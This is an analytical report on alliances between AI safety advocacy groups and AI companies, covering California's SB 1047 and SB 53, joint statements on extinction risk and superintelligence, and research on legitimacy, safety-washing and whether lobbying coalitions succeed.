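# Coalitions between AI safety advocates and industry leaders: legitimacy gains and capture risks

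## Who the allies are and what ties them together

AI safety advocates are people or groups outside government that campaign for safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI), whether against future catastrophes or against harms that already occur. In the coalitions this report covers, they pursue a policy together with industry leaders, who are executives, founders or major investors of companies that build or sell advanced AI. Technology philanthropists, who give away fortunes made in the same industry, often also take part. Such coalitions date back to at least 2015, and people on every side dispute whether they have made the rules on AI stronger or weaker.

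Suppose a small advocacy group has drafted a bill with a sympathetic legislator. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, offers to support the bill publicly if the legislator accepts certain amendments. If the company backs the bill, opponents can no longer dismiss it as the work of people who do not understand the technology. But the amendments may remove the part that would have constrained the company. If the group refuses them, it may keep a stronger bill that never becomes law.

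California's SB 1047 came close to this pattern in 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, its sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt written plans for preventing catastrophes, and would have let the state sue over inadequate plans before any harm occurred. In July Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, told a committee chair that it would support the bill only if legislators made all of its proposed amendments. Anthropic wanted to drop a planned state agency and to limit enforcement before any harm largely to honesty and transparency. In return, the quality of a company's plan would count in deciding its liability after a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes, but not all.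 In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. Nobody can know how the original text would have fared.

### Four terms

In this report, a coalition is any arrangement, from a joint letter to shared funding, in which advocates pursue a policy with industry leaders or technology philanthropists. It needs no name, membership or formal agreement.

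Legitimacy is an audience's belief that an actor or a demand is proper and deserves a hearing, so it depends on the audience. A developer's endorsement of a bill may reassure a governor but make a consumer group suspicious of it.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or regulators away from the public interest and towards its own. In political argument, people often use the term more loosely as an accusation. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). To establish capture under the stricter definition, a critic must show that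 a company steered a rule and that the public lost by it, not just that the company approved of the rule.

Co-optation occurs when an organisation absorbs critics into its structures in a way that weakens their opposition. It differs from capture, which concerns rules and regulators, so a company could co-opt its critics without affecting any law.

### The parties and their divisions

Some advocacy groups worry mainly about catastrophe, either from AI systems that escape human control or from people who use AI to carry out mass attacks. These groups include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. They and their allies disagree about how closely to work with AI companies. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, the successor to SB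 1047, and the California State Assembly listed Anthropic among its supporters. In November 2026, by contrast, leaders of all five groups signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors and the public while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". The statement does not identify the pledges or the regulation. According to the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center led the campaign and the statement had more than 1,000 signatures. Two years earlier, the center's Action Fund had sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic half endorsed.

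Other groups campaign over present harms, including harms to children, workers and privacy. An alliance with a developer caused a split here too. In autumn 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media and technology, proposed a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI responded in December with a competing measure that mirrored a bill Governor Newsom had signed in October, and critics called the move manipulative. In January the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) described as the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. Two other online-safety groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, then circulated a letter to lawmakers attacking it. LAist reported that critics of the measure said it would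 shield technology companies from accountability.

The two kinds of advocate have also quarrelled with each other. The researchers Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji accused the catastrophic-risk side of pushing speculative dangers that distract from harms such as algorithmic bias. In Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* (2024), a writer from that side recounted the charge and replied that the quarrel mostly helped companies that wanted no rules at all. The writer noted that both camps had supported the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in September 2026. In an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, she said that talk of existential risk was again displacing present dangers, such as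 the military use of AI.

Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They have taken opposing sides on some laws, and a single company may hold several positions at once. OpenAI joined Common Sense Media on child safety, while its president and some of its investors financed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that says it favours tighter regulation.

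Among investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) stands out for opposing state regulation. It backed super PACs that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, as Stan reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Investors do not share one view, however. Geoff Ralston, former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and founder of the Safe AI Fund, signed the November statement against Anthropic. So did Guillaume Verdon, a founder better known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster.

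Technology philanthropists have differed over where to put their money and what safety requires. After attending a conference on AI safety in 2015, Musk funded a $10 million programme of research grants, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supported a developer directly, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. It made the grant even though it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, as it explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse.

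### Five kinds of tie

The ties between these parties take five forms: joint statements, endorsements of bills, money, people and access to models.

Joint statements are the least demanding tie between safety advocates and industry leaders, because a company can sign one without accepting any legally enforceable duty. In January 2015, all three co-founders of DeepMind signed an open letter calling for more research on "robust and beneficial" AI. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers who had done most to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, also signed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge listed the signers in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

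By endorsing a bill, a company commits itself to a particular text. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53 (KQED, 2025). In its announcement, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than on what it called the prescriptive technical mandates of the year before.

Money can flow in either direction between developers and their allies. Open Philanthropy's grant went to a developer. In 2026 Anthropic, a developer, gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, though Sledge noted that Anthropic barred the recipient from spending it on elections.

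People also link the allies by sitting on boards and moving between employers. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. He was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and planned to visit the office about once a week. Staff also leave companies and become their critics, as Shoker did.

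Access to models lets outsiders examine systems that the public cannot see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. This access gives outsiders knowledge they could not get otherwise, but unless a law requires it, their work depends on the company's continued consent.

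### From Puerto Rico to the 2026 elections

- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute brought AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with no press present and a rule against sharing anyone's remarks without permission, as the Future of Life Institute recorded in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The open letter that followed eventually drew more than five thousand signatures.
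- December 2015: Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit with a mission to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, an idea that Amodei later wrote "made little sense back then".
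- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined advocates and academics in signing a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group of academics and industry experts to advise on a replacement.
- August 2025: Leading the Future began operations, and Public First followed some months later to oppose it.
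- September 2025: SB 53 became law on the 29th, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
- Early 2026: Illinois became another state in which Anthropic backed a transparency bill; Amodei has since credited the company with helping to pass that bill, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
- The 2026 primaries: The two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million, of which $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing one candidate, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores.
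- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83* (2026).
- November 2026: AI super PACs lost their largest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety released its statement against Anthropic, on the eve of the company's stock market launch.

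### Why the ties arose

The companies held much of the relevant expertise. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic objected that the officials who would set standards under SB 1047 lacked first-hand experience of developing frontier models. A company that hopes to avoid prescriptive rules has an interest in making that argument. Yet legislators who wanted regulation also started from what companies were already doing. The office of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, said in a State Senate press release that SB 53 would create a level playing field by turning the developers' voluntary commitments into law.

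Access to information was just as unequal. Many developers had written detailed safety plans, but the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether the companies followed them or what their tests had found, as Anthropic itself acknowledged in August 2024. An advocate who wanted this information had to persuade a company to disclose it or a legislature to require disclosure.

The gap in resources between safety advocates and AI companies grew with the industry. Open Philanthropy thought its 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI was large enough to need a public explanation, while Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion. Even in 2017, Open Philanthropy expected that if transformative AI came soon, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It therefore expected the grant's main benefit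 to come from the partnership, which would give it a part in OpenAI's safety decisions, a better understanding of the field and relationships with leading researchers. It also hoped that close involvement with a leading developer would lend legitimacy to safety research elsewhere.

Many of the people involved already knew one another. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and the founders of DeepMind had all signed the same letter before OpenAI existed. Knowing one another helped them start working together, but it also made it harder to show outsiders that they were independent. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

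## What legitimacy is and what each side gains

When an AI safety advocate and a chief executive appear together, the advocate looks less fringe and the executive looks more responsible. How much legitimacy each gains depends on the audience.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) brings together a large literature on how organisations win acceptance and sorts legitimacy into three kinds: pragmatic, moral and cognitive.

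Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. The organisation scholars Reinecke and Bommel describe audiences who calculate whether an exchange favours them. A large developer's acceptance of a bill is useful reassurance to a state legislator who wants to regulate AI without driving employers away. Anthropic's support for SB 53 offered California's legislators this reassurance, whatever they thought of the company.

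Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's view of what is right. Parents may support rules on children's chatbots because they think companies owe children protection, even if their own families gain nothing. Common Sense Media could bring moral legitimacy to its joint ballot measure with OpenAI, but it could also lose some, as it did with the online-safety groups that attacked the measure.

Something has cognitive legitimacy when its audience understands it easily or takes it for granted. The idea that AI could wipe out humanity used to lack this legitimacy. According to *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024), for decades only a few bloggers, academics and self-taught enthusiasts took the idea seriously. By 2024 its proponents were giving TED talks and senior federal officials were listening. Officials can treat a claim as a normal subject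 for a meeting without agreeing with it.

The three kinds of legitimacy can conflict. A developer's endorsement may give a bill pragmatic legitimacy with a minister who worries about investment, but reduce its moral legitimacy with voters who conclude that the company wrote it.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was mainly an attempt to win cognitive legitimacy. The signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, where the center said that people could find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and that it hoped to open up discussion.

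*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the AI extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among them. No leader of Meta had signed. The press release also listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

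The organisers kept the text to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could all sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the companies, where some employees signed it.

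The executives' signatures helped the advocates show that people inside the industry shared their worry. Hendrycks called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private, and said people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

The companies gained from the press coverage. The center headlined its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but The New York Times put "Industry Leaders Warn" in its headline, and DW's headline began with "Top AI executives". Reporters evidently thought the executives were the news, and their coverage made the people building the technology the public face of caution about it.

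In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the one that reviews climate science. The statement's effect in Washington is less clear. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May, and Altman had already told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government intervention, so the executives did not need the statement to get a hearing. Biden's executive order on AI followed in October, but nobody can isolate the statement's contribution to it.

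Some critics thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased or incorrect answers. Others doubted the companies' motives. Arnold and Toner report that some campaigners against present harms saw talk of extinction as a "sleight-of-hand trick" that technology companies used to distract the public from damage their products were already doing. Roose pointed out that many of the leaders who wanted tighter regulation were also racing to build the technology faster than their competitors.

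The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction charge in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one of the two. It does not establish whether legislators, who have limited time, neglected present harms because of warnings about existential risk, or what the executives intended.

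### Telling safety-washing from sincere cooperation

A company engages in safety-washing when it uses safety language or safety partners to improve its reputation without a matching change in conduct. The definition is based on conduct because motives are hard to observe and often mixed. An executive can sincerely propose regulation that would also benefit the company. In September 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new AI regulation, and that the proposals would also be good for his business in the long run (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*).

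To test for safety-washing, an observer needs a dated promise that is specific enough to break. They can then compare what the company did before and after the promise, especially when keeping it was expensive. Sincere cooperation should leave traces, such as a postponed release, an embarrassing test result that the company published, or private lobbying for a rule it praised in public. If the company would have done all this without the promise, it has not deceived anyone, but its partners have changed nothing.

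This test barely applies to the 2023 statement, because the signers did not promise to do anything and so had no promise to break. Signing was therefore an easy way for an executive to look responsible, but that does not show that any particular executive was insincere.

Altman's support at the time for licensing the makers of large AI models was more specific. OpenAI's president later helped to finance Leading the Future, part of a super PAC effort against state AI rules. The two positions are in tension, but they do not prove safety-washing. An executive's political donations do not necessarily reflect company policy, and a person can support federal licensing while opposing fifty separate state laws. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had worked to defeat a federal licensing bill.

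Accusations against Anthropic have to meet the same standard. To check the accusation in the November 2026 statement that Anthropic had weakened its pledges, a reader would need to compare the old and new wording, then find a decision the company made differently because of the change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a company-funded body that would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in an opinion piece, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the brokers' body, but no agency would oversee the new one. The authority will be easier to judge once it has had to delay a member's product or report something a member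 wanted to keep quiet.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute recruited a different range of signers for its 2025 statement on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform the best human minds. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

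The signers included Prince Harry and Meghan, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*), as well as the entrepreneur Richard Branson (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). Hinton and Bengio also signed, as they had in 2023. The Future of Life Institute emphasized that Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, had both signed. It counted more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the first day.

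The three chief executives who had signed in 2023 were missing from the 2025 list, largely because of what it demanded. An executive could agree in 2023 that extinction was worth preventing without changing the company's work, while the 2025 signers wanted to prohibit something that several companies were openly trying to build. The institute gave up any assurance that industry would accept its proposal, but it could make a definite demand and show support from people who otherwise agree on very little. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) observed that the signers came from "across the ideological spectrum".

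Even so, the campaign drew on executives' earlier admissions, which advocates could quote without having the executives as partners. The Daily Beast reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both statements, defended the second as a reasonable request for safety measures on a technology that "according to its developers" might well cause human extinction.

No ban followed. Semafor noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. The companies' leaders did endorse a possible slowdown in September 2026, but Olson traced that to a series of hacking incidents and striking new model capabilities, so their endorsement is weak evidence that the petition influenced them.

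### Public support and distrust of the companies

Polls suggest that advocates do not need executives to persuade the American public that AI needs rules. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, only 5% of Americans supported unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, but Austin cites two independent polls from 2026 that also show majority support for rules. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

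The pause question covered both AI models and data centres, so some of the 63% may have been thinking about electricity bills or local building work. Independent safety standards are also easy to support before anyone has specified what they would forbid.

Trust in the companies is much lower than support for rules. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that about six in ten US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. A company's endorsement could therefore make a popular rule look suspect to voters. These polls cannot show how often that happens because they measured opinions of companies and rules separately.

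When four AI companies endorsed a possible slowdown in September 2026, influential critics in Washington and business objected within days. Olson found suspicion among Trump administration officials, business leaders wary of competition and supporters of open models, which companies can adapt with their own data. They feared that new rules would give the leading developers too much power. Some also distrusted safety organisations, including evaluators with financial or personal ties to the developers. Olson still considered the four companies' agreement a big step towards regulation, but thought that distrust made quick action unlikely.

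### Whether mixed coalitions succeed more often

Political scientists have studied how lawmakers and officials respond to coalitions of unlike groups, mostly on subjects other than AI. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk 2024) reports that the first studies found either no correlation or a negative one between lobbying in a coalition and getting the desired policy. Later researchers looked at who was in the coalition and found more of a link.

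Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She measured success by whether a coalition attained its policy preferences. Coalitions with a wider mix of social and economic interests did significantly better than less diverse ones on issues where many advocates were active, but worse where few were. She argues that when many advocates are active, policymakers fear a backlash and so value signs of broad support, while the partners have more reason to overcome their differences. By this account, AI safety advocates would gain most from a mixed alliance on a prominent AI bill and might do better with like-minded partners on an obscure one.

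The most detailed numbers come from the US Congress. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017), a dissertation that led to a 2020 journal article, examined 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Lorenz checked whether a committee had taken up each bill, either by holding a session to amend it or by reporting it to the full chamber. He also counted the industries and causes represented among each bill's supporters and subtracted the number among its opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

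Each additional interest among supporters was associated with about 3% higher odds that a committee would consider the bill, with the other measured factors held constant. Lorenz also compared bills one standard deviation below and above the average diversity of support, a gap of about 18 interests. The more diverse support was associated with a 9.3% higher probability of consideration, and the model's coefficients suggest this figure is in percentage points. Across a similar range, having more organisations without more variety was associated with a 10.8% lower probability. Campaign contributions made little measurable difference.

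By this measure, one AI company may add a new interest to a coalition of advocates, but a second company from the same industry adds none. A trade union or a children's charity could add as much as the first company, so Lorenz's result supports a broad coalition more clearly than an alliance with AI companies in particular. The association appeared for bills sponsored by the majority party and under divided government, when different parties control Congress and the White House or the two chambers, but not for minority-party bills as a whole. A sponsor's position mattered far more. A majority-party member of the relevant committee had roughly twelve times the odds of a minority-party legislator outside it.

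In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz illustrated the pattern with two Republican bills from 2017. The bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents represented a much wider array of interests than its supporters. The tax cut that passed had more opponents than supporters, but its supporters were more diverse.

In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) studied the 1996 US welfare reform in detail. She argued that groups representing poor people made up for their lack of resources by working with diverse partners, who brought other resources and helped them communicate information to policymakers. The groups chose different partners for different issues. A study of one reform can show how such alliances worked, but it cannot estimate their effect in general.

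Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed by US federal agencies. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with many types of organisation, but showed no such preference for bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Coalitions had more influence on less prominent issues, whereas Junk found that diversity hurt coalitions on such issues. The settings may explain the difference, since agency staff who read technical comments face different pressures than politicians do in a public fight. A related study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, examined groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. It found that organisational diversity and financial capacity predicted influence,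 but coalition work alone did not.

### Why success does not prove influence

A diverse coalition may succeed for reasons other than its diversity. Lorenz, drawing on Phinney's work, noted that such coalitions tend to form when an issue is prominent, its consequences are uncertain and the contest is close. Those conditions can also affect whether a bill advances. Lorenz adjusted for prominence and for how evenly matched the two sides were, but had no good measure of uncertainty.

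Causation could also run the other way, because groups may join a bill once it looks likely to pass. Lorenz thought it unlikely that groups that joined late would consistently add new kinds of interests to the supporters' side, and he controlled for the total number of groups. The data also covered only about 9% of the bills introduced in most of the period, and researchers had chosen some of those bills because they were already advancing. Committees had reported 21% of the bills in the sample, compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz expected this to make the effect look smaller than it was, but the sample still provides little evidence about bills that attracted no attention.

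AI safety advocates may attract a company to their coalition by weakening their bill, and the weaker bill may then pass because it requires less. A researcher who counts passage as success would credit the alliance, even if advocates who wanted the original text considered the result a defeat.

Policymakers can also read too much into a show of agreement. Dodyk modelled two groups that gather evidence on whether a policy is good and choose what to show a policymaker. Competing groups each have reason to reveal what they know, but groups that join forces can run two tests and show only the favourable one. The policymaker cannot tell whether they hid a bad result or never ran a second test. In one of Dodyk's examples, a policy starts with a 25% chance of being good, and a single favourable test raises that to 60%. If the groups run two tests and need only one favourable result, those figures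 imply a chance of about 51%. Coalitions behave this way in the model when their members' interests differ moderately and the policymaker has only a weak alternative. When the alternative is strong, the groups have to combine their evidence to win, and the policymaker can end up better informed.

Experiments can separate the effect of who endorses a bill from the effect of what it says. In *Teaming up with strangers*, Junk and Aizenberg used a survey experiment to study how groups choose partners, which earlier researchers had studied through correlations. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) is a closer parallel to a company's endorsement. Its researcher recruited congressional staff for a simulation of lobbying on health policy and varied whether the lobbying coalition was credible, to test the theory that busy staff pay more attention to who is asking than to the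 content of the request. A version for AI would give voters and legislative staff the same bill and change only the endorsers, naming a developer, an advocacy group, both or neither.

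## When an industry endorsement is evidence about a bill

An experiment of that kind could show whether a developer's endorsement changes legislators' minds. Whether it should depends on what the developer stands to lose. A legislator can learn more from the support of a party that a rule would burden than from the support of those expected to favor it.

### Advice from a biased adviser

Legislators usually know less about AI than the companies that build it, so they take advice from people with interests of their own. Calvert (1985) analysed how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice and found that seeking out a biased source can make sense. Myers (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that when a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. For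 example, a general who usually favours war is worth listening to when advising against one.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model and can be used to calculate the effect. An adviser gains *a* + *e* if a project goes ahead and nothing if it does not. Everyone knows the adviser's leaning, *a*, but only advisers know *e*, the part of the project's value that all parties share, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*t* and *t*. The adviser recommends the project if *a* + *e* is at least zero. The policymaker should expect *e* to average (*t* − *a*)/2 after a recommendation and −(*t* + *a*)/2 after an objection.

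If *t* is 10, an adviser with a leaning of −6 recommends the project only when *e* is at least 6, so the recommendation implies an average *e* of 8. An adviser with a leaning of +6 recommends it whenever *e* is at least −6, which implies an average of only 2. An objection implies an average of −2 if it comes from the hostile adviser and −8 if it comes from the friendly one. So a legislator can learn a good deal when a safety group opposes a safety bill, but not much when a company does.

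A hostile adviser's rare approval is stronger evidence than a like-minded adviser's, but the like-minded adviser is more useful over the long run. The hostile adviser in the example recommends the project only one time in five, and its objections the rest of the time tell the policymaker little. This is consistent with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which showed that a well-informed party whose interests differ from the listener's will report only roughly what it knows, and that its messages in general become more informative as the two sides' preferences converge.

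A policymaker may also want advice to help persuade someone else. In Letterie and Swank's model, a policymaker who favours a project but needs a strongly sceptical parliament to approve it does better with an adviser whose leaning is closer to parliament's. The sponsor of an AI bill is often in this position, and may want a company's support to show to colleagues and a governor who are not convinced.

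Expertise can make up for some bias. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader who began by consulting both may drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead.

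### A worked example

Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of being good for the public, and then a company that the bill would regulate supports it. Suppose the company backs 60% of good bills and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 such bills, it would back 30 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. Since 30 of the 40 bills it backs are good, its support raises the legislator's estimate to 75%.

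Now suppose the company would profit from the bill, perhaps because the rules would burden its rivals more. It still backs 60% of good bills, but it also backs 50% of bad ones, which makes 30 good bills and 25 bad ones. Its endorsement then raises the legislator's estimate only to about 55%. An endorsement from an advocacy group that backs 95% of good safety bills and 80% of bad ones would raise the estimate about as much, to 54%.

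The weight of an endorsement depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 3 to 1 for the company that bears the cost and 1.2 to 1 for the company that profits. A legislator who cannot tell which company is endorsing the bill, and thinks the two equally likely, should put the estimate at about 63%. If the company that bears the cost does not endorse the bill, the estimate falls to 33%.

A company has good reason to oppose a bad bill that imposes useless burdens, but little reason to oppose one that requires almost nothing. Its endorsement is therefore better evidence that companies can comply with a bill than that the bill will protect anyone.

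Bargaining complicates this calculation. If legislators remove independent audits from a bill and a company then endorses it, the endorsement is evidence about the bill without audits. It does not show that the audits were a mistake, because the company had reason to resist them whether or not they would have worked. The less a bill burdens a company, the more willing the company will be to back a bad version, so the concession also moves its endorsement from the 75% case towards the 55% case. A legislator has to compare the amended text with the original before deciding how much weight to give the endorsement.

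### Anthropic's terms for SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a good test because Anthropic put its terms in writing before the legislature amended the bill. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed requiring any company that spends more than $100 million to train a model to publish a safety plan, without the state deciding the plan's contents. It also wanted legislators to remove provisions it considered unrelated to catastrophic risk, including a uniform pricing rule and a requirement that cloud providers check the identity of customers buying large amounts of computing power.

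Legislators amended SB 1047 in August. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares them with Anthropic's requests and with the California State Assembly's description of SB 53.

| Provision | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53, September 2025 |
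|---|---|---|---|
| State oversight | No new Frontier Model Division | No division, but a nine-member board overseeing an existing agency | No board; a state department advises legislators on whom the law should cover |
| Penalties before any harm | Only for failing to publish or follow a plan, for false statements about it, or for an imminent catastrophe | Civil penalties only for imminent risk; court orders still possible | Fines for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements or failure to follow the developer's own plan |
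| Liability after a catastrophe | Quality of the plan to count in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | As Anthropic requested | No such provision |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | None | Simpler rules, but still in the bill | None |
| Independent audits | No request | Mandatory, with binding rules for auditors | None |

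The August amendments also dropped the uniform pricing rule and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with the more familiar legal duty of reasonable care. Legislators kept the identity checks and added binding rules for auditors, which made the auditing provisions stricter.

In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill now imposed "a feasible compliance burden" on companies like itself. It still worried that the auditing rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

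Anthropic leaned towards the bill even though legislators had not met all its terms, so its August letter is better evidence than an endorsement from a company that got everything it wanted. Anthropic was also well placed to judge whether compliance was feasible, because it would have had to comply. But the letter was a hedged opinion about a bill that Anthropic had already made less demanding, so it is not evidence for the original text. Anthropic's July objections do not show that the original was bad either, since a company could be expected to resist a new regulator with wide powers.

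### OpenAI, Musk and the veto

On the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks involved national security, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI did object to giving state bodies responsibility for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Still, OpenAI mostly argued about who should regulate, which gave a legislator little help in judging whether the safety plans or audits would work.

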